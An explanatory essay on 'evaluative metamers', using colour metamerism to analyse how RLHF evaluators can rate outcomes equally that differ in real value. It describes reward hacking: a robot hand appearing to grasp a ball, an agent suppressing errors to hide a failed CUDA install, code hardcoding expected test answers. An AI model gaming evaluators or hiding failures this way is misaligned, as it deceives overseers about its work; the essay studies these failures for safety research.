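# Evaluative metamers: outcomes that look equally good to human judges but differ in what matters

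## Background: colours that match and outcomes that look equally good

Evaluative metamers are outcomes that an evaluator rates the same but that differ in how good they are. The term is not established. It is borrowed from colour science, where "metamers" are physically different things that produce the same response in an observer, such as two fabrics that match under shop lights but not in daylight. The analogy matters for AI because developers train many AI systems to do whatever human evaluators, or models of those evaluators, approve of.

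A simple example comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots on the judgments of people who watched short videos of the robots' behaviour. One simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, OpenAI, 2017) reports that the hand instead learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) reports that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand had grasped the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

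Video loses depth because every point along one line of sight lands on the same spot in the image. A hand around a ball can therefore look nearly the same as a hand some way in front of it. The evaluators wanted a grasp and approved because they believed they saw one. They were wrong about where the hand was, not about whether a grasp was good. To help people judge depth, OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene, which added the missing evidence without changing the task or anyone's standards.

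### Why two surfaces match under one light and not another

The light a surface sends to the eye depends on its reflectance, which is the fraction of light it reflects at each wavelength, and on the illuminant, which is the light falling on it, described by its power at each wavelength. The light that leaves the surface is the product of the two at each wavelength, so even a cloth that reflects red strongly sends back little red light under a lamp that emits little red. *One-to-Many Spectral Upsampling of Reflectances and Transmittances* (2023) notes that the gem alexandrite looks green in sunlight and red by candlelight, although its own spectrum stays the same.

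The eye keeps very little of the information in a light's spectrum. The retina has three classes of cone, the cells behind colour vision, which respond best to long, middle and short wavelengths. Each cone adds up light across a broad band and passes on a single quantity. Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues (2024), in *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?*, call this the principle of univariance, under which a cone's signal carries no information about the wavelengths of the light that caused it, and no later stage of vision can recover that information. The three cone classes together reduce a whole spectrum to three numbers, called the colour signal. An observer therefore cannot tell a pure yellow light at 580 nanometres from a suitable mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres. Television and colour printing depend on such matches.

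A dyer can make two grey cloths that match in daylight but look different under an incandescent lamp. The first cloth reflects every wavelength about equally. The second reflects slightly more than the first in some bands and slightly less in others, balanced so that in daylight each class of cone catches the same total amount of light from both cloths. An incandescent lamp's light is weak at the blue end and strong at the red end, which changes how much each band contributes to those totals. The surpluses and deficits then no longer cancel for every class of cone, so the cloths look different.

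Foster (2025), in *Frequency of mismatching surface colors in the wild*, uses the term illuminant metamerism for pairs of surfaces that match under one illuminant and differ under another. Metamer mismatching is the failure of the match. A change of observer can also cause it, since cone sensitivities vary somewhat from person to person.

### Training on human verdicts

Reinforcement learning adjusts an AI system's behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for scoring how gracefully a system grasps a ball or how helpfully it answers a question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the system on human comparisons or ratings of its behaviour.

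*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes in full the method behind the robot hand. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict their choices. During training, the reward model takes the place of the human by scoring the robot's practice, and the robot's behaviour shifts towards higher scores. Meanwhile, people compare new clips, which are used to update the reward model. According to OpenAI, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, compared with some 70 hours of simulated practice. The drawback is that people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored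 the rest.

The reward model gives each clip a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring clip, and equal scores predict an even chance. Evaluators could also mark two clips as equally good. Christiano and colleagues counted that answer as half a vote for each clip, which pushes the two scores together. So when two clips look the same to the evaluator but actually differ, the reward model learns to score them alike, just as it does for clips that really match.

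The misjudged grasp differs from ordinary human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons. Misjudgments of the grasp may not cancel out, because everyone who watches from the same camera lacks the same evidence, and more viewers at that angle would tend to repeat the mistake.

Developers of language models adopted the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, fit a reward model to human preferences between its answers, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code that must pass tests, and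 they use AI systems as judges. The evaluator may therefore be a person, a reward model, another AI system or a set of tests.

In each case the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The proxy in RLHF is the reward model's score, and the goal is something like an answer that helps the user. Lambert says that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the system serves people in use. He connects the problem to Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". He also distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a system memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A system that over-optimizes a proxy does get better at what the proxy measures, on new examples as well as old, but what the proxy measures is not quite the goal.

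Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. The robot hand is a standard example. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the hand tricked the reward model, while OpenAI writes that it tricked the evaluators. Both can be true, because a reward model trained on the judgments of fooled evaluators will score the false grasp as they did.

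The term also covers more than such cases. A survey of failures in AI evaluation, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), includes exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests, manipulating the environment where the tests run, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. A program that passes its tests because it contains the expected answers, and would fail on any other input, is an evaluative metamer of a correct program. A system that rewrites the tests has not produced a metamer, because a metamer passes tests that work as designed.

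### From colours to outcomes

Defining evaluative metamers precisely requires two terms. A verdict is the score or approval that an evaluator gives on the available evidence. True value is how good an outcome is by the standard that the same evaluator would apply with full information. The definition therefore covers only what evaluators miss by their own standards, not disagreements about what is good. The parts of the colour case correspond to those of the robot hand case as follows.

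| Colour | Evaluation | The robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reflectance of a surface | State of the world | Where the hand is, and whether it holds the ball |
| Illuminant | Conditions of evaluation: evidence, time, tools and test cases | A short video from one camera |
| Colour signal | Verdict | Approval of the clip |
| Metamer mismatching | Verdicts that come apart under new conditions | The gap becomes visible once the scene has depth lines |

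Nothing in the colour column corresponds to true value. When two cloths match, neither is better because of its reflectance, and a hidden difference can at worst spoil the match later. With outcomes, the hidden difference may be in the very thing the task was meant to achieve.

The closest published idea to evaluative metamers is the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" of Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. It holds that human objectives have many dimensions, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and that training compresses them into a simple score. Different behaviours then get the same score, so a valid proof may earn the same reward as a fabricated argument. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to this compression, to optimization pressure, and to the way the system and evaluator adapt to each other during training. Their hypothesis organizes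 a large literature but does not measure how much information any given evaluator loses. Colour scientists have measured such losses for the eye and worked out exactly how a change of light affects a colour match.

### Three claims to keep apart

The analogy bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Evaluative metamers exist, and some of them differ in true value by enough to matter.
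2. They come apart when the conditions of evaluation change.
3. Optimizers, meaning any processes that search for or train towards outcomes with better verdicts, are drawn to the bad member of the pair.

A spectrum varies continuously, but the eye reduces it to three numbers. *Color constancy in real-world settings* points out that there must therefore be many metamers, different spectra that produce the same colour signal. The paper treats it as an open question whether the metamers that occur in nature cause any trouble for perception. Similarly, almost any evaluator's verdict covers states of the world that differ somehow, if only in the position of a dust grain. It is a separate question whether, and how often, those states differ in anything important.

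Colour research provides encouraging evidence for the second claim. Morimoto and colleagues took 20,132 measured reflectances, from flowers, fruit, leaves, skin and manufactured objects, and simulated flat surfaces under ten real lighting environments, six outdoors and four indoors. The light in these environments varies with direction, for example with sunlight from one side and skylight from another, so tilting a surface changes the light that reaches it. Of the pairs that looked alike to normal colour vision at some tilt, 88.5% outdoors and 81.5% indoors became distinguishable at another tilt. The simulation used ideal matte surfaces and the study did not test human observers, but the result indicates how much a small change of conditions can reveal.

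Like tilting a surface, adding depth lines to the image of the robot hand worked because it gave judges information about the hidden difference. A sharper picture from the same camera would have shown the hand in more detail, but perhaps no more of the gap behind it. OpenAI added the lines in response to a trick its researchers already knew about, which is easier than guessing what judges might be missing.

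Colour science is least helpful for the third claim, because nothing about daylight selects for surfaces that will fool the eye. A closer analogy is a dyer who adjusts a recipe until it matches a sample under the workshop lamp. Such a match can fail in other light, as carmakers find when seat fabrics, plastics and paints match under fluorescent light but not in the sun. But the dyer is trying to match the sample and gains nothing from the later mismatch.

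There is also a logical difficulty, because if two outcomes get exactly the same verdict, the verdict gives an optimizer no reason to prefer either. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. A fully clean house and a house where only the kitchen is dirty both score two, but the first is worth three to the owner and the second is worth two, so they are evaluative metamers. Yet this reward is "unhackable" in the paper's formal sense, since no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores one and is worth one, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores zero and is worth two.

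Something besides the tie must therefore favour the bad member, most likely the lower effort it requires. If scrubbing the kitchen takes effort and earns no reward, a robot that minimizes effort will leave it dirty. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that training pushes systems into an evaluator's blind spots because high reward is easier to obtain there. For example, it is easier for a robot to hold its hand in front of a ball than to close its fingers around it. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking with software tools on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a version of it tuned by reinforcement learning, at 13.9%. That is one comparison within one family of models, and the loopholes may include tampering as well as false matches.

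## How judgment compresses a state of the world

The colour signal consists of three sums, and writing them out shows which differences between surfaces they leave out. Let x(λ) be a surface's reflectance at wavelength λ, a number between 0 and 1. Let p(λ) be the power of the illuminant at that wavelength, and rᵢ(λ) the sensitivity of the i-th class of cone. Logvinenko, Funt and Godau, in *Metamer Mismatching*, write the response of that class as

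φᵢ(x) = ∫ x(λ) p(λ) rᵢ(λ) dλ

The integral adds up the product of the three quantities across the visible spectrum, and its values for the three classes of cone make up the colour signal Φ(x) = (φ₁(x), φ₂(x), φ₃(x)). Two surfaces x and x′ are metamers under this illuminant if Φ(x) = Φ(x′). *Rethinking Colour Constancy* uses the same formula but restricts it to matte surfaces, which have no highlights.

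The illuminant and the cone's sensitivity affect the cone's response only through their product, which weights the reflectance at each wavelength. Logvinenko and colleagues point out that changing the lamp is therefore formally equivalent to changing the eye. Similarly, in evaluation, a new set of test cases and a new judge both change how much each feature of an outcome counts.

### Counting what the readings miss

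Suppose someone records a spectrum every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700. That gives 31 numbers, which the eye reduces to three sums. A change to the spectrum goes unseen if it leaves all three sums the same, which gives three equations in 31 unknowns. The spectrum can therefore change in at least 28 independent directions without affecting the colour signal.

The same argument applies to any readings that are weighted sums of features. If a state has N independent features, n readings leave at least N − n directions of change undetected. The number is higher if some readings repeat others, as when two sensors have the same sensitivity. *Physically Plausible Spectral Reconstruction* applies this count to a camera with three independent sensors. *Matrix-R Theory* describes how to split any spectrum into a part that the sensor responses fully determine and a remainder that produces no response,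 which colour scientists call "metameric black". In daylight, the light from the dyer's two grey cloths differs by a metameric black.

Some surfaces have no metamers. A perfectly white surface already reflects all the light at every wavelength, so it cannot reflect more in one band to make up for reflecting less in another, and no other surface matches its colour. Logvinenko and colleagues note that the same is true of every surface whose colour signal lies at the outer limit of what surfaces can produce.

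### From events to a verdict

An evaluator sees some evidence, forms a view of what probably happened, and bases the verdict on that view rather than directly on features of the world. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes these steps for RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did.

Let s be a complete course of events, and O(s) the evidence of it that reaches the evaluator, such as a log file. On seeing evidence o, the evaluator assigns a probability B(s′|o) to each course of events s′ that might lie behind it. The belief matrix B collects these probabilities, with one row for each possible piece of evidence and one column for each course of events. The true return G(s) is what a course of events is worth to the evaluator. Multiplying the matrix by G gives an average of the possible returns, weighted by belief:

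(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s′|o) G(s′), summed over all s′

The judged return of what actually happened is then G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)). Here G is the true value and G_obs is the verdict. Two courses of events are evaluative metamers if they have the same G_obs but different G. Ordinary RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that, when events fully determine the evidence, it therefore learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

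Their main example is an AI agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can try to install CUDA normally, try with a command that suppresses error messages, or stop. The table gives the values if hiding a failure subtracts one extra point and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure when the log does not mention CUDA.

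| What happened after the drivers were in place | Log entry about CUDA | True value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded, normal logging | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation succeeded, errors suppressed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stopped | None | 1 | −2 |
| Installation failed, errors suppressed | None | −5 | −2 |
| Installation failed, normal logging | Error | −4 | −4 |

The agent that stopped and the agent that hid a failure leave the same log, so even a careful evaluator can't tell them apart. The evaluator gives both a score of −2, the average of their true values, 1 and −5. This is a loss of evidence, as with the robot hand.

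Information can also be lost after the evidence has arrived. Suppose the evaluator is more suspicious and puts the chance of a hidden failure at five in six. A log that doesn't mention CUDA is now worth 1 × 1/6 − 5 × 5/6 = −4, the same as a log with a visible error. The evaluator can easily tell the two logs apart, but the verdict is a single number and doesn't record the difference, even though an agent that stopped did five points better than one that tried and failed.

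*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) makes a similar division, treating the person giving feedback as a communication channel with two stages, each of limited capacity. The channel starts from what the person wants, rather than from events in the world, then passes through the person's thinking and ends in the feedback.

Sometimes the evaluator has all the evidence but does not understand it. Lang and Forré, in their follow-up to the 2024 paper, describe a block of valid code with a security vulnerability that the evaluator misses despite being able to read every line. They represent the code by the strength of four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. The true strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1), the same as for valid code without the vulnerability. The same weights give the code's true value when applied to the actual strengths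 and the evaluator's verdict when applied to the believed ones. A fuller log would not help this evaluator, but more time, more expertise or a tool for finding vulnerabilities might.

### Two programs with one score

An invented example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a piece of software has three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: its quality on common cases q, its quality on rare cases r, and its polish p, meaning how tidy and finished it looks. What the reviewer ultimately cares about is that the software works, on rare cases as much as on common ones:

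V = 0.5q + 0.5r

In an ordinary review, the reviewer mostly tries common cases, touches few rare ones and looks at the interface the whole time. The resulting verdict is

M = 0.6q + 0.1r + 0.3p

| Program | Common cases q | Rare cases r | Polish p | Verdict M | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The programs do equally well on common cases. Y is far worse on rare ones, which lowers its review score by 0.06, but its extra polish raises the score by the same amount. Since polish has three times the weight of rare cases in M, a small cosmetic improvement can offset a large defect.

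With three features and one reading, the counting argument gives two unseen directions. In one, the trade between X and Y, rare-case quality falls by three units for each unit of added polish. In the other, common-case quality rises by one unit while polish falls by two. The first lowers the true value and the second raises it, so some mixture of the two must leave it unchanged. A program Z with q = 0.95, r = 0.65 and p = 0.15 differs from X in every feature but has the same verdict, 0.68, and the same true value, 0.8, so the number of unseen directions does not measure how much they matter.

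Like a perfectly white surface, a program with a perfect score under M has no metamers, because it can score 1 only if all three features are at 1. This holds only if every feature carries some weight. If the review ignored rare cases completely, a program could get full marks and fail on all of them.

The formula for M is consistent with information being lost at different stages. A reviewer might score each feature on a form and then add up the scores using these weights. The forms for X and Y would differ, but their totals would match. Or the reviewer might form a general impression from a demonstration in which rare cases hardly come up, and then no form would show the difference.

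Psychologists have long described judgment with pairs of equations like V and M. In Egon Brunswik's "lens model", a person estimates something they can't observe directly, such as the height of a skyscraper, from cues such as the number of floors. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) sets out the usual version, in which one linear equation weights the cues by how they relate to the truth and another weights them by how the person uses them. A mismatch between the two sets of weights can cause errors of judgment.

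Some evidence suggests that appearance affects how people judge AI answers. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model to HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between AI responses. Educational content had the largest positive weight (0.283), followed by a structure with clear, distinct sections (0.206). In a second dataset, SHP, greater length and detail had a weight of 0.170. These results show that an answer can gain approval through features that a system could improve without making the content more correct. The judges may still have been right to favor these features, because good structure helps readers and detail can be useful.

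### Noise, disagreement and harmless differences

If a reviewer scores X at 0.71 one day and 0.65 the next, the difference is random error, and averaging many reviews reduces it. Averaging would not distinguish X from Y, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same score, 0.68, for both.

The lens model separates the two problems. If the errors in the two equations are unrelated, Scholten and colleagues explain, a judge's accuracy is the product of three quantities: how predictable the truth is from the cues, how consistently the judge uses them, and how well the judge's weights match the right ones. Random error lowers consistency, while M's weights lower the match. If the three features vary independently and by equal amounts across programs, even a reviewer who applies M perfectly will make judgments that correlate with V at only about 0.73.

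Psychologists have also tested the effect of removing the noise. In "bootstrapping", they fit an equation to a judge's past decisions and then use the equation in place of the judge. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains that the equation uses the cues with perfect consistency, which no human judge does. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined the results of many studies in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* and found that the equations were more successful than the judges.

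A reward model is also a model of its judges, so it can be more consistent than the people who trained it. But if it learns their weights accurately, it will score X and Y the same every time. Similarly, Lang and colleagues show that enough comparisons reveal what an evaluator values, even when the evidence is noisy, provided that the evidence carries information about every difference and the evaluator reasons correctly about it. Unlike noise, which slows learning, missing evidence can leave a question open however much data there is.

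A disagreement about values can also look like an evaluative metamer. If a company's customers never run into the rare cases, the true value for that company might be q, and X and Y would be equally good. Someone who cares about rare cases would object to the tie, but the reviewer has missed nothing by the company's own standard. One way to tell the two apart is to show the reviewer the results on rare cases. If the reviewer then prefers X, the tie came from missing information. If the reviewer understands the results and still rates the programs equally, the disagreement is about what software should do.

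Pooled data make this harder to see. When half the reviewers firmly prefer X and half firmly prefer Y, the reward model learns nearly equal scores for the two programs, just as it would if everyone had found them equally good. Lang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a single evaluator with fixed values. They suggest this is reasonable when evaluators follow a written policy on how the AI system should behave. The assumption is less reasonable when developers collect ratings from the general public.

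Many of the differences that a verdict leaves out are ones it ought to leave out. In the installation example, the two successful runs produce the same log and are both worth 11. The evaluator cannot tell whether the agent suppressed error messages, but there were no errors to hide, so nothing is lost by the values in the example. (The logs alone could not confirm that the evaluator values the two runs equally, which becomes a problem for anyone trying to work out those values from the verdicts.)

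In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviews Emmons, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, about a more everyday case. Most people do not know which name is on page 79 of the phone book. An assistant that read the book aloud would leave them with more accurate beliefs than one that did nothing, but it would be strange to accuse the idle assistant of deception. Emmons answers that the reward function picks out the parts of the world that a person cares about, and the phone book may not be among them.

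So an ideal evaluator would still compress, discarding a great deal of information but none that affects the true value, V. The best possible review of the software would ignore polish, and programs that differed only in polish would tie, as they should.

### Where the analogy strains

In the formula, cones respond to light by adding, so the same metameric black is invisible on any surface to which it can be added. People often don't judge by adding. A reviewer might reject any program that crashes during the demonstration, whatever its other merits, or stop caring about polish once it is good enough. A trade-off that goes unnoticed between two decent programs could then be obvious between two bad ones. If the verdict varies smoothly, the counting argument still works for small changes, but the directions of change that go unnoticed differ from one state to the next.

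Scholten and colleagues cite a synthesis of 50 years of research which found that linear equations describe a lot of human judgment well. They also report an objection from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues that a good fit does not show that people weigh and add up all the cues, since simpler rules can predict about as accurately. One such rule is to decide by the most informative cue that separates the options. In experiments that Scholten and colleagues describe, most participants weighed and added the cues except under special conditions, including a cost for looking up each cue, where more than half used the single-cue rule. Much of this research uses short tasks with a handful of cues, unlike reviewing a large program.

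*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming linearity where it fails can significantly affect learning preferences, ranking people or items, and comparing the importance of criteria. The paper offers an algorithm with a weaker assumption, that a better result on a criterion never lowers the overall score. The software example satisfies that condition, but so do many curved functions. M is therefore best taken as an illustration of how a false match arises, not as a model of how reviewers think.

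It is also unclear what N should be for a state of the world. Anyone can sample the wavelengths of a spectrum as finely as needed, but nobody has a list of the independent features of a software project, and a longer list would add mostly trivial ones. Lang and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in their own model, since people facing a complex environment do not form beliefs about its entire state. They suggest modelling beliefs about the features that matter to the evaluator, as Lang and Forré later did. A single score, let alone a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, still contains far less information than any sensible description of a project, but the number of unseen directions does not measure the risk.

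Judgment differs most from colour vision in that verdicts depend on beliefs about where the evidence came from, whereas a cone responds the same way to the same light whatever its source. In the installation example, if the log has no entry about CUDA, an evaluator who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% arrives at 0.4, and one who puts it at 90% arrives at −4.4. Similarly, a software reviewer may give weight to polish because, among the programs they have seen, careful programmers usually produced tidy work. That inference can be sound for those programs but fail for a system that has learned to produce tidy work without the care.

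Well-founded beliefs can partly make up for missing evidence. Lang and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the environment works and what policy the AI system follows (its rule for choosing actions) would judge that policy correctly on average. Suppose an agent stops half the time and hides a failed installation the other half. An evaluator who knew this would give every log without a CUDA entry a score of −2. Each score would be three points too high or too low, but the average would be correct.

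If the agent instead always attempts the installation with errors suppressed, and succeeds half the time, a log that does not mention CUDA always means a hidden failure. An evaluator who knew the policy would score those logs −5 and the successes 11, for a correct average of 3. An evaluator who still put the chance of a hidden failure at 50% would score them −2 and 11, for an average of 4.5. Lang and colleagues call the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic. Training makes it harder to meet, because the policy keeps changing while the evaluator's beliefs may still fit an earlier version.

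## How far outcomes with the same verdict can differ in value

The value range of a verdict runs from the lowest to the highest true value that an outcome with that verdict can have. In the installation example, the verdict of −2 has a range from −5, for the agent that hid a failure, to 1, for the agent that stopped. The verdict of 11 has only one possible true value.

The range of value among outcomes with the same verdict is more informative than a finding that a reward is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not settle whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. A proxy is hackable whether it sometimes ranks a very good answer above a slightly better one or sometimes ranks a disaster above a good answer.

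Colour scientists can calculate the corresponding range for the eye, and the same method works for a simple model of an evaluator.

### Relighting every surface that matches

Surfaces that produce the same colour signal under one light usually produce different signals under a second light. The mismatch body of the original signal is the set of all theتsignals these surfaces produce under the second light. It includes signals from surfaces that nobody has made, since any reflectance between 0 and 1 at each wavelength counts.

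Infinitely many surfaces match, so nobody can relight them all. Earlier researchers generated a sample of matching surfaces and relit those, which gave them points inside the body but didn't show how far away its edge was. Logvinenko and colleagues instead consider both lights at once. With a single sensor, every possible surface gives a pair of readings, one under each light. If the first reading is plotted horizontally and the second vertically, the pairs for all possible surfaces fill a solid region. A vertical line at the known first reading passes through the pairs for all the matching surfaces, and the points where it enters and leaves the region are the limits of the second reading.

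In their example, the sensor has one of the three standard sensitivity curves used in colour measurement. The first light is D65, a standard form of daylight, and the second is A, a standard tungsten lamp. A surface that gives a reading of 35 in daylight can give any reading from 20.5 to 58 under tungsten. Knowing the daylight reading narrows the range considerably, but the highest possible tungsten reading is still almost three times the lowest.

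The surfaces with the highest and lowest tungsten readings reflect either all or none of the light at each wavelength. Every wavelength a surface reflects adds to both readings, but tungsten light is relatively strong at the red end, so the ratio of what a wavelength adds to the tungsten reading to what it adds to the daylight reading is higher for red. To get the highest tungsten reading, a surface should therefore reflect everything at the wavelengths with the highest ratio until its daylight reading reaches 35, and nothing at the others. If it reflected only part of the light across some band, it could raise its tungsten reading without changing the daylight one by reflecting more at the wavelengths in that band with higher ratios and less at those with lower ratios. Starting instead from the wavelengths with the lowest ratio, towards the blue end, gives the lowest tungsten reading.

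Every reading between the limits is also possible. If two surfaces both read 35 in daylight, a checkerboard of the two, too fine for the sensor to resolve, also reads 35 in daylight. Under tungsten, it reads the average of the two surfaces, and changing the proportions of the squares gives all the readings in between. *Calculating Metamer Sets Without Spectral Calibration* (Alsam and Finlayson, 2005) uses the same property for cameras, where a mixture of spectra produces the same mixture of camera responses. The set of possible readings is therefore convex, which means it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The boundary of a convex set determines the rest, so a calculation only has to find the extremes.

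With three classes of cone, each surface produces six readings, three under each of the two lights. The possible readings form a six-dimensional region. Fixing the three readings under the first light leaves a three-dimensional slice of that region, called the mismatch body. *Metamer Mismatch Volumes* (Logvinenko, Godau and Funt, 2012) presents this as the one-sensor calculation with more dimensions.

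The surfaces on the boundary still reflect either all or none of the light at each wavelength, but they can switch between the two many times across the spectrum. To simplify the computation, Logvinenko and colleagues allowed at most five switches, knowing the result would be approximate. Mackiewicz, Rivertz and Finlayson (2018), in *Spherical sampling methods for the calculation of metamer mismatch volumes*, found boundary surfaces with as many as 18 switches for the change from daylight to tungsten. In their tests on a flat grey surface, the five-switch method gave volumes roughly 25% to 70% too small. Their own method picks a direction, finds the surface whose readings under the second light go furthest that way while still matching under the first, and repeats this for many other directions. Forsythe and Funt (2026), in *Improving Uniformity of Vertex Distributions in Spherical Sampling*,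 still start from this method, though they note that many directions lead to the same corner of the body.

### Twenty matching surfaces and a circle of hues

*Rethinking Colour Constancy* reports a calculation, published in 2015, for 20 coloured papers covering the full range of hues in the Munsell system, a standard collection of colour samples. The calculation also included flat grey, an ideal surface that reflects half the light at every wavelength. It used eight pairs of lights, each going from neutral to yellow, blue, green or red, or the reverse.

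The measure of mismatch is the volume of the mismatch body as a percentage of the colour solid's volume. The colour solid is the set of all colour signals that surfaces can produce under the second light.

| Coloured light | 20 papers, neutral to coloured (average) | 20 papers, coloured to neutral (average) | Flat grey, neutral to coloured | Flat grey, coloured to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.008% | 0.008% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
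| Blue | 1.3% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Green | 3.3% | 4.7% | 13% | 9.7% |
| Red | 8.8% | 11.1% | 47% | 20% |

Percentages of volume can make a body sound smaller than it is. A body with the same shape as the colour solid, but a quarter as long in each direction, would fill only 1.6% of it. The reported volumes also come from the five-switch method, so the true volumes are probably larger.

The average mismatch is more than a thousand times greater for the red light than for the yellow. If the second light were a dimmer copy of the first, there would be no mismatch, because every wavelength would keep its relative weight. Likewise, if features had the same relative weights in the verdict as in the true value, outcomes with equal verdicts would be equally good.

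Logvinenko and colleagues also calculated 20 reflectances that all match flat grey under a green light but would have 20 different hues under a neutral light, making up a complete hue circle. One of these surfaces would reflect all light between 454 and 493 nanometres, between 520 and 543, and above 568, and none at other wavelengths.

*Rethinking Colour Constancy* shows 20 Munsell papers that lie inside the mismatch body of flat grey for the change from green to neutral light. The papers do not match one another under the green light, and only illustrate the colours that surfaces matching under that light could take under the neutral one. The body contains 14% of the 1,600 papers in the full Munsell collection, or 81% if differences in brightness are ignored.

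More ordinary lights also produce some mismatch. In *Metamer Mismatch Volumes of Flat Grey*, Funt, Mirzaei and Logvinenko found that when the light changed from a white LED to daylight, the mismatch body of flat grey filled 1% of the colour solid. This corresponds to about 22% of the solid's size in each direction.

All these results show what is possible, not what is common. In the experiment that supplied the papers and lights, four people matched papers across different lights much better than the size of the mismatch bodies suggests. Zhang, Funt and Mirzaei found in *Metamer mismatching in practice versus theory* that mismatch bodies based on real surfaces are substantially smaller than the theoretical ones. Funt and colleagues accept that their examples are worst cases, but argue that such cases need to be taken into account until a good theory explains why they cannot occur.

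### Why extreme colours have no metamers

White and the other colours on the edge of the colour solid have no metamers, as long as the light contains every visible wavelength and the sensors respond at least slightly to each one.

A signal on the edge is the most extreme that any surface can produce in some direction. To produce it, a surface has to reflect all the light at wavelengths that move the signal in that direction and none at wavelengths that move it back. Any other reflectance falls short, so only one reflectance can produce the signal.

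Centore (2012), in *Non-Metamerism of Boundary Colours in Multi-Primary Displays*, proves a similar result for screens that mix four or more coloured lights. Such a screen can make a colour on the edge of its range in exactly one way, but can make any colour inside the range in more than one way. The result for edge colours holds only if no mixture of two of the lights matches a third, because otherwise the screen could swap that mixture for the third light even at the edge. Centore notes that the proof extends to surfaces.

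Mismatch increases away from the edge. Logvinenko and colleagues calculated mismatch bodies for greys from black to white and found that the largest was at mid-grey and that they shrank towards both ends. A mid-grey surface reflects half the light at each wavelength, which leaves the most room for a matching surface to reflect more in one band and less in another.

### The range of value behind a review score

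In the software example, the review score was M = 0.6q + 0.1r + 0.3p and the true value was V = 0.5q + 0.5r, where q is quality on common cases, r is quality on rare cases and p is polish, each from 0 to 1. The range of values for a given score can be found by holding M fixed and finding the lowest and highest V, as with the limits of the tungsten reading. But V is the reviewer's own standard, while a surface's colour under tungsten light is no truer than its colour under other lights.

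Rearranging the formula for the score gives q = (M − 0.1r − 0.3p)/0.6. Substituting this into the formula for V gives

V = (5/6)M + (5/12)r − (1/4)p

Among programs with the same score, those that handle rare cases better are worth more. Although polish does no harm in itself, more polished programs are worth less at the same score because less of their score can come from how well they work.

Take M = 0.68, the score of programs X and Y. The first term is 5/6 × 0.68 = 0.567.

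- **Highest value:** With perfect rare-case quality and no polish, V = 0.567 + 0.417 = 0.98. The program needs q = (0.68 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.97, which is possible.
- **Lowest value:** With no rare-case quality and perfect polish, V = 0.567 − 0.25 = 0.32. The program needs q = (0.68 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.63, which is also possible.

The most extreme pair with that score therefore differs in value by much more than X and Y, which are worth 0.8 and 0.5. The table gives the range of values for each of four scores.

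| Score M | Lowest V | Worst program (q, r, p) | Highest V | Best program (q, r, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33, 0, 1 | 0.83 | 0.67, 1, 0 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.63, 0, 1 | 0.98 | 0.97, 1, 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

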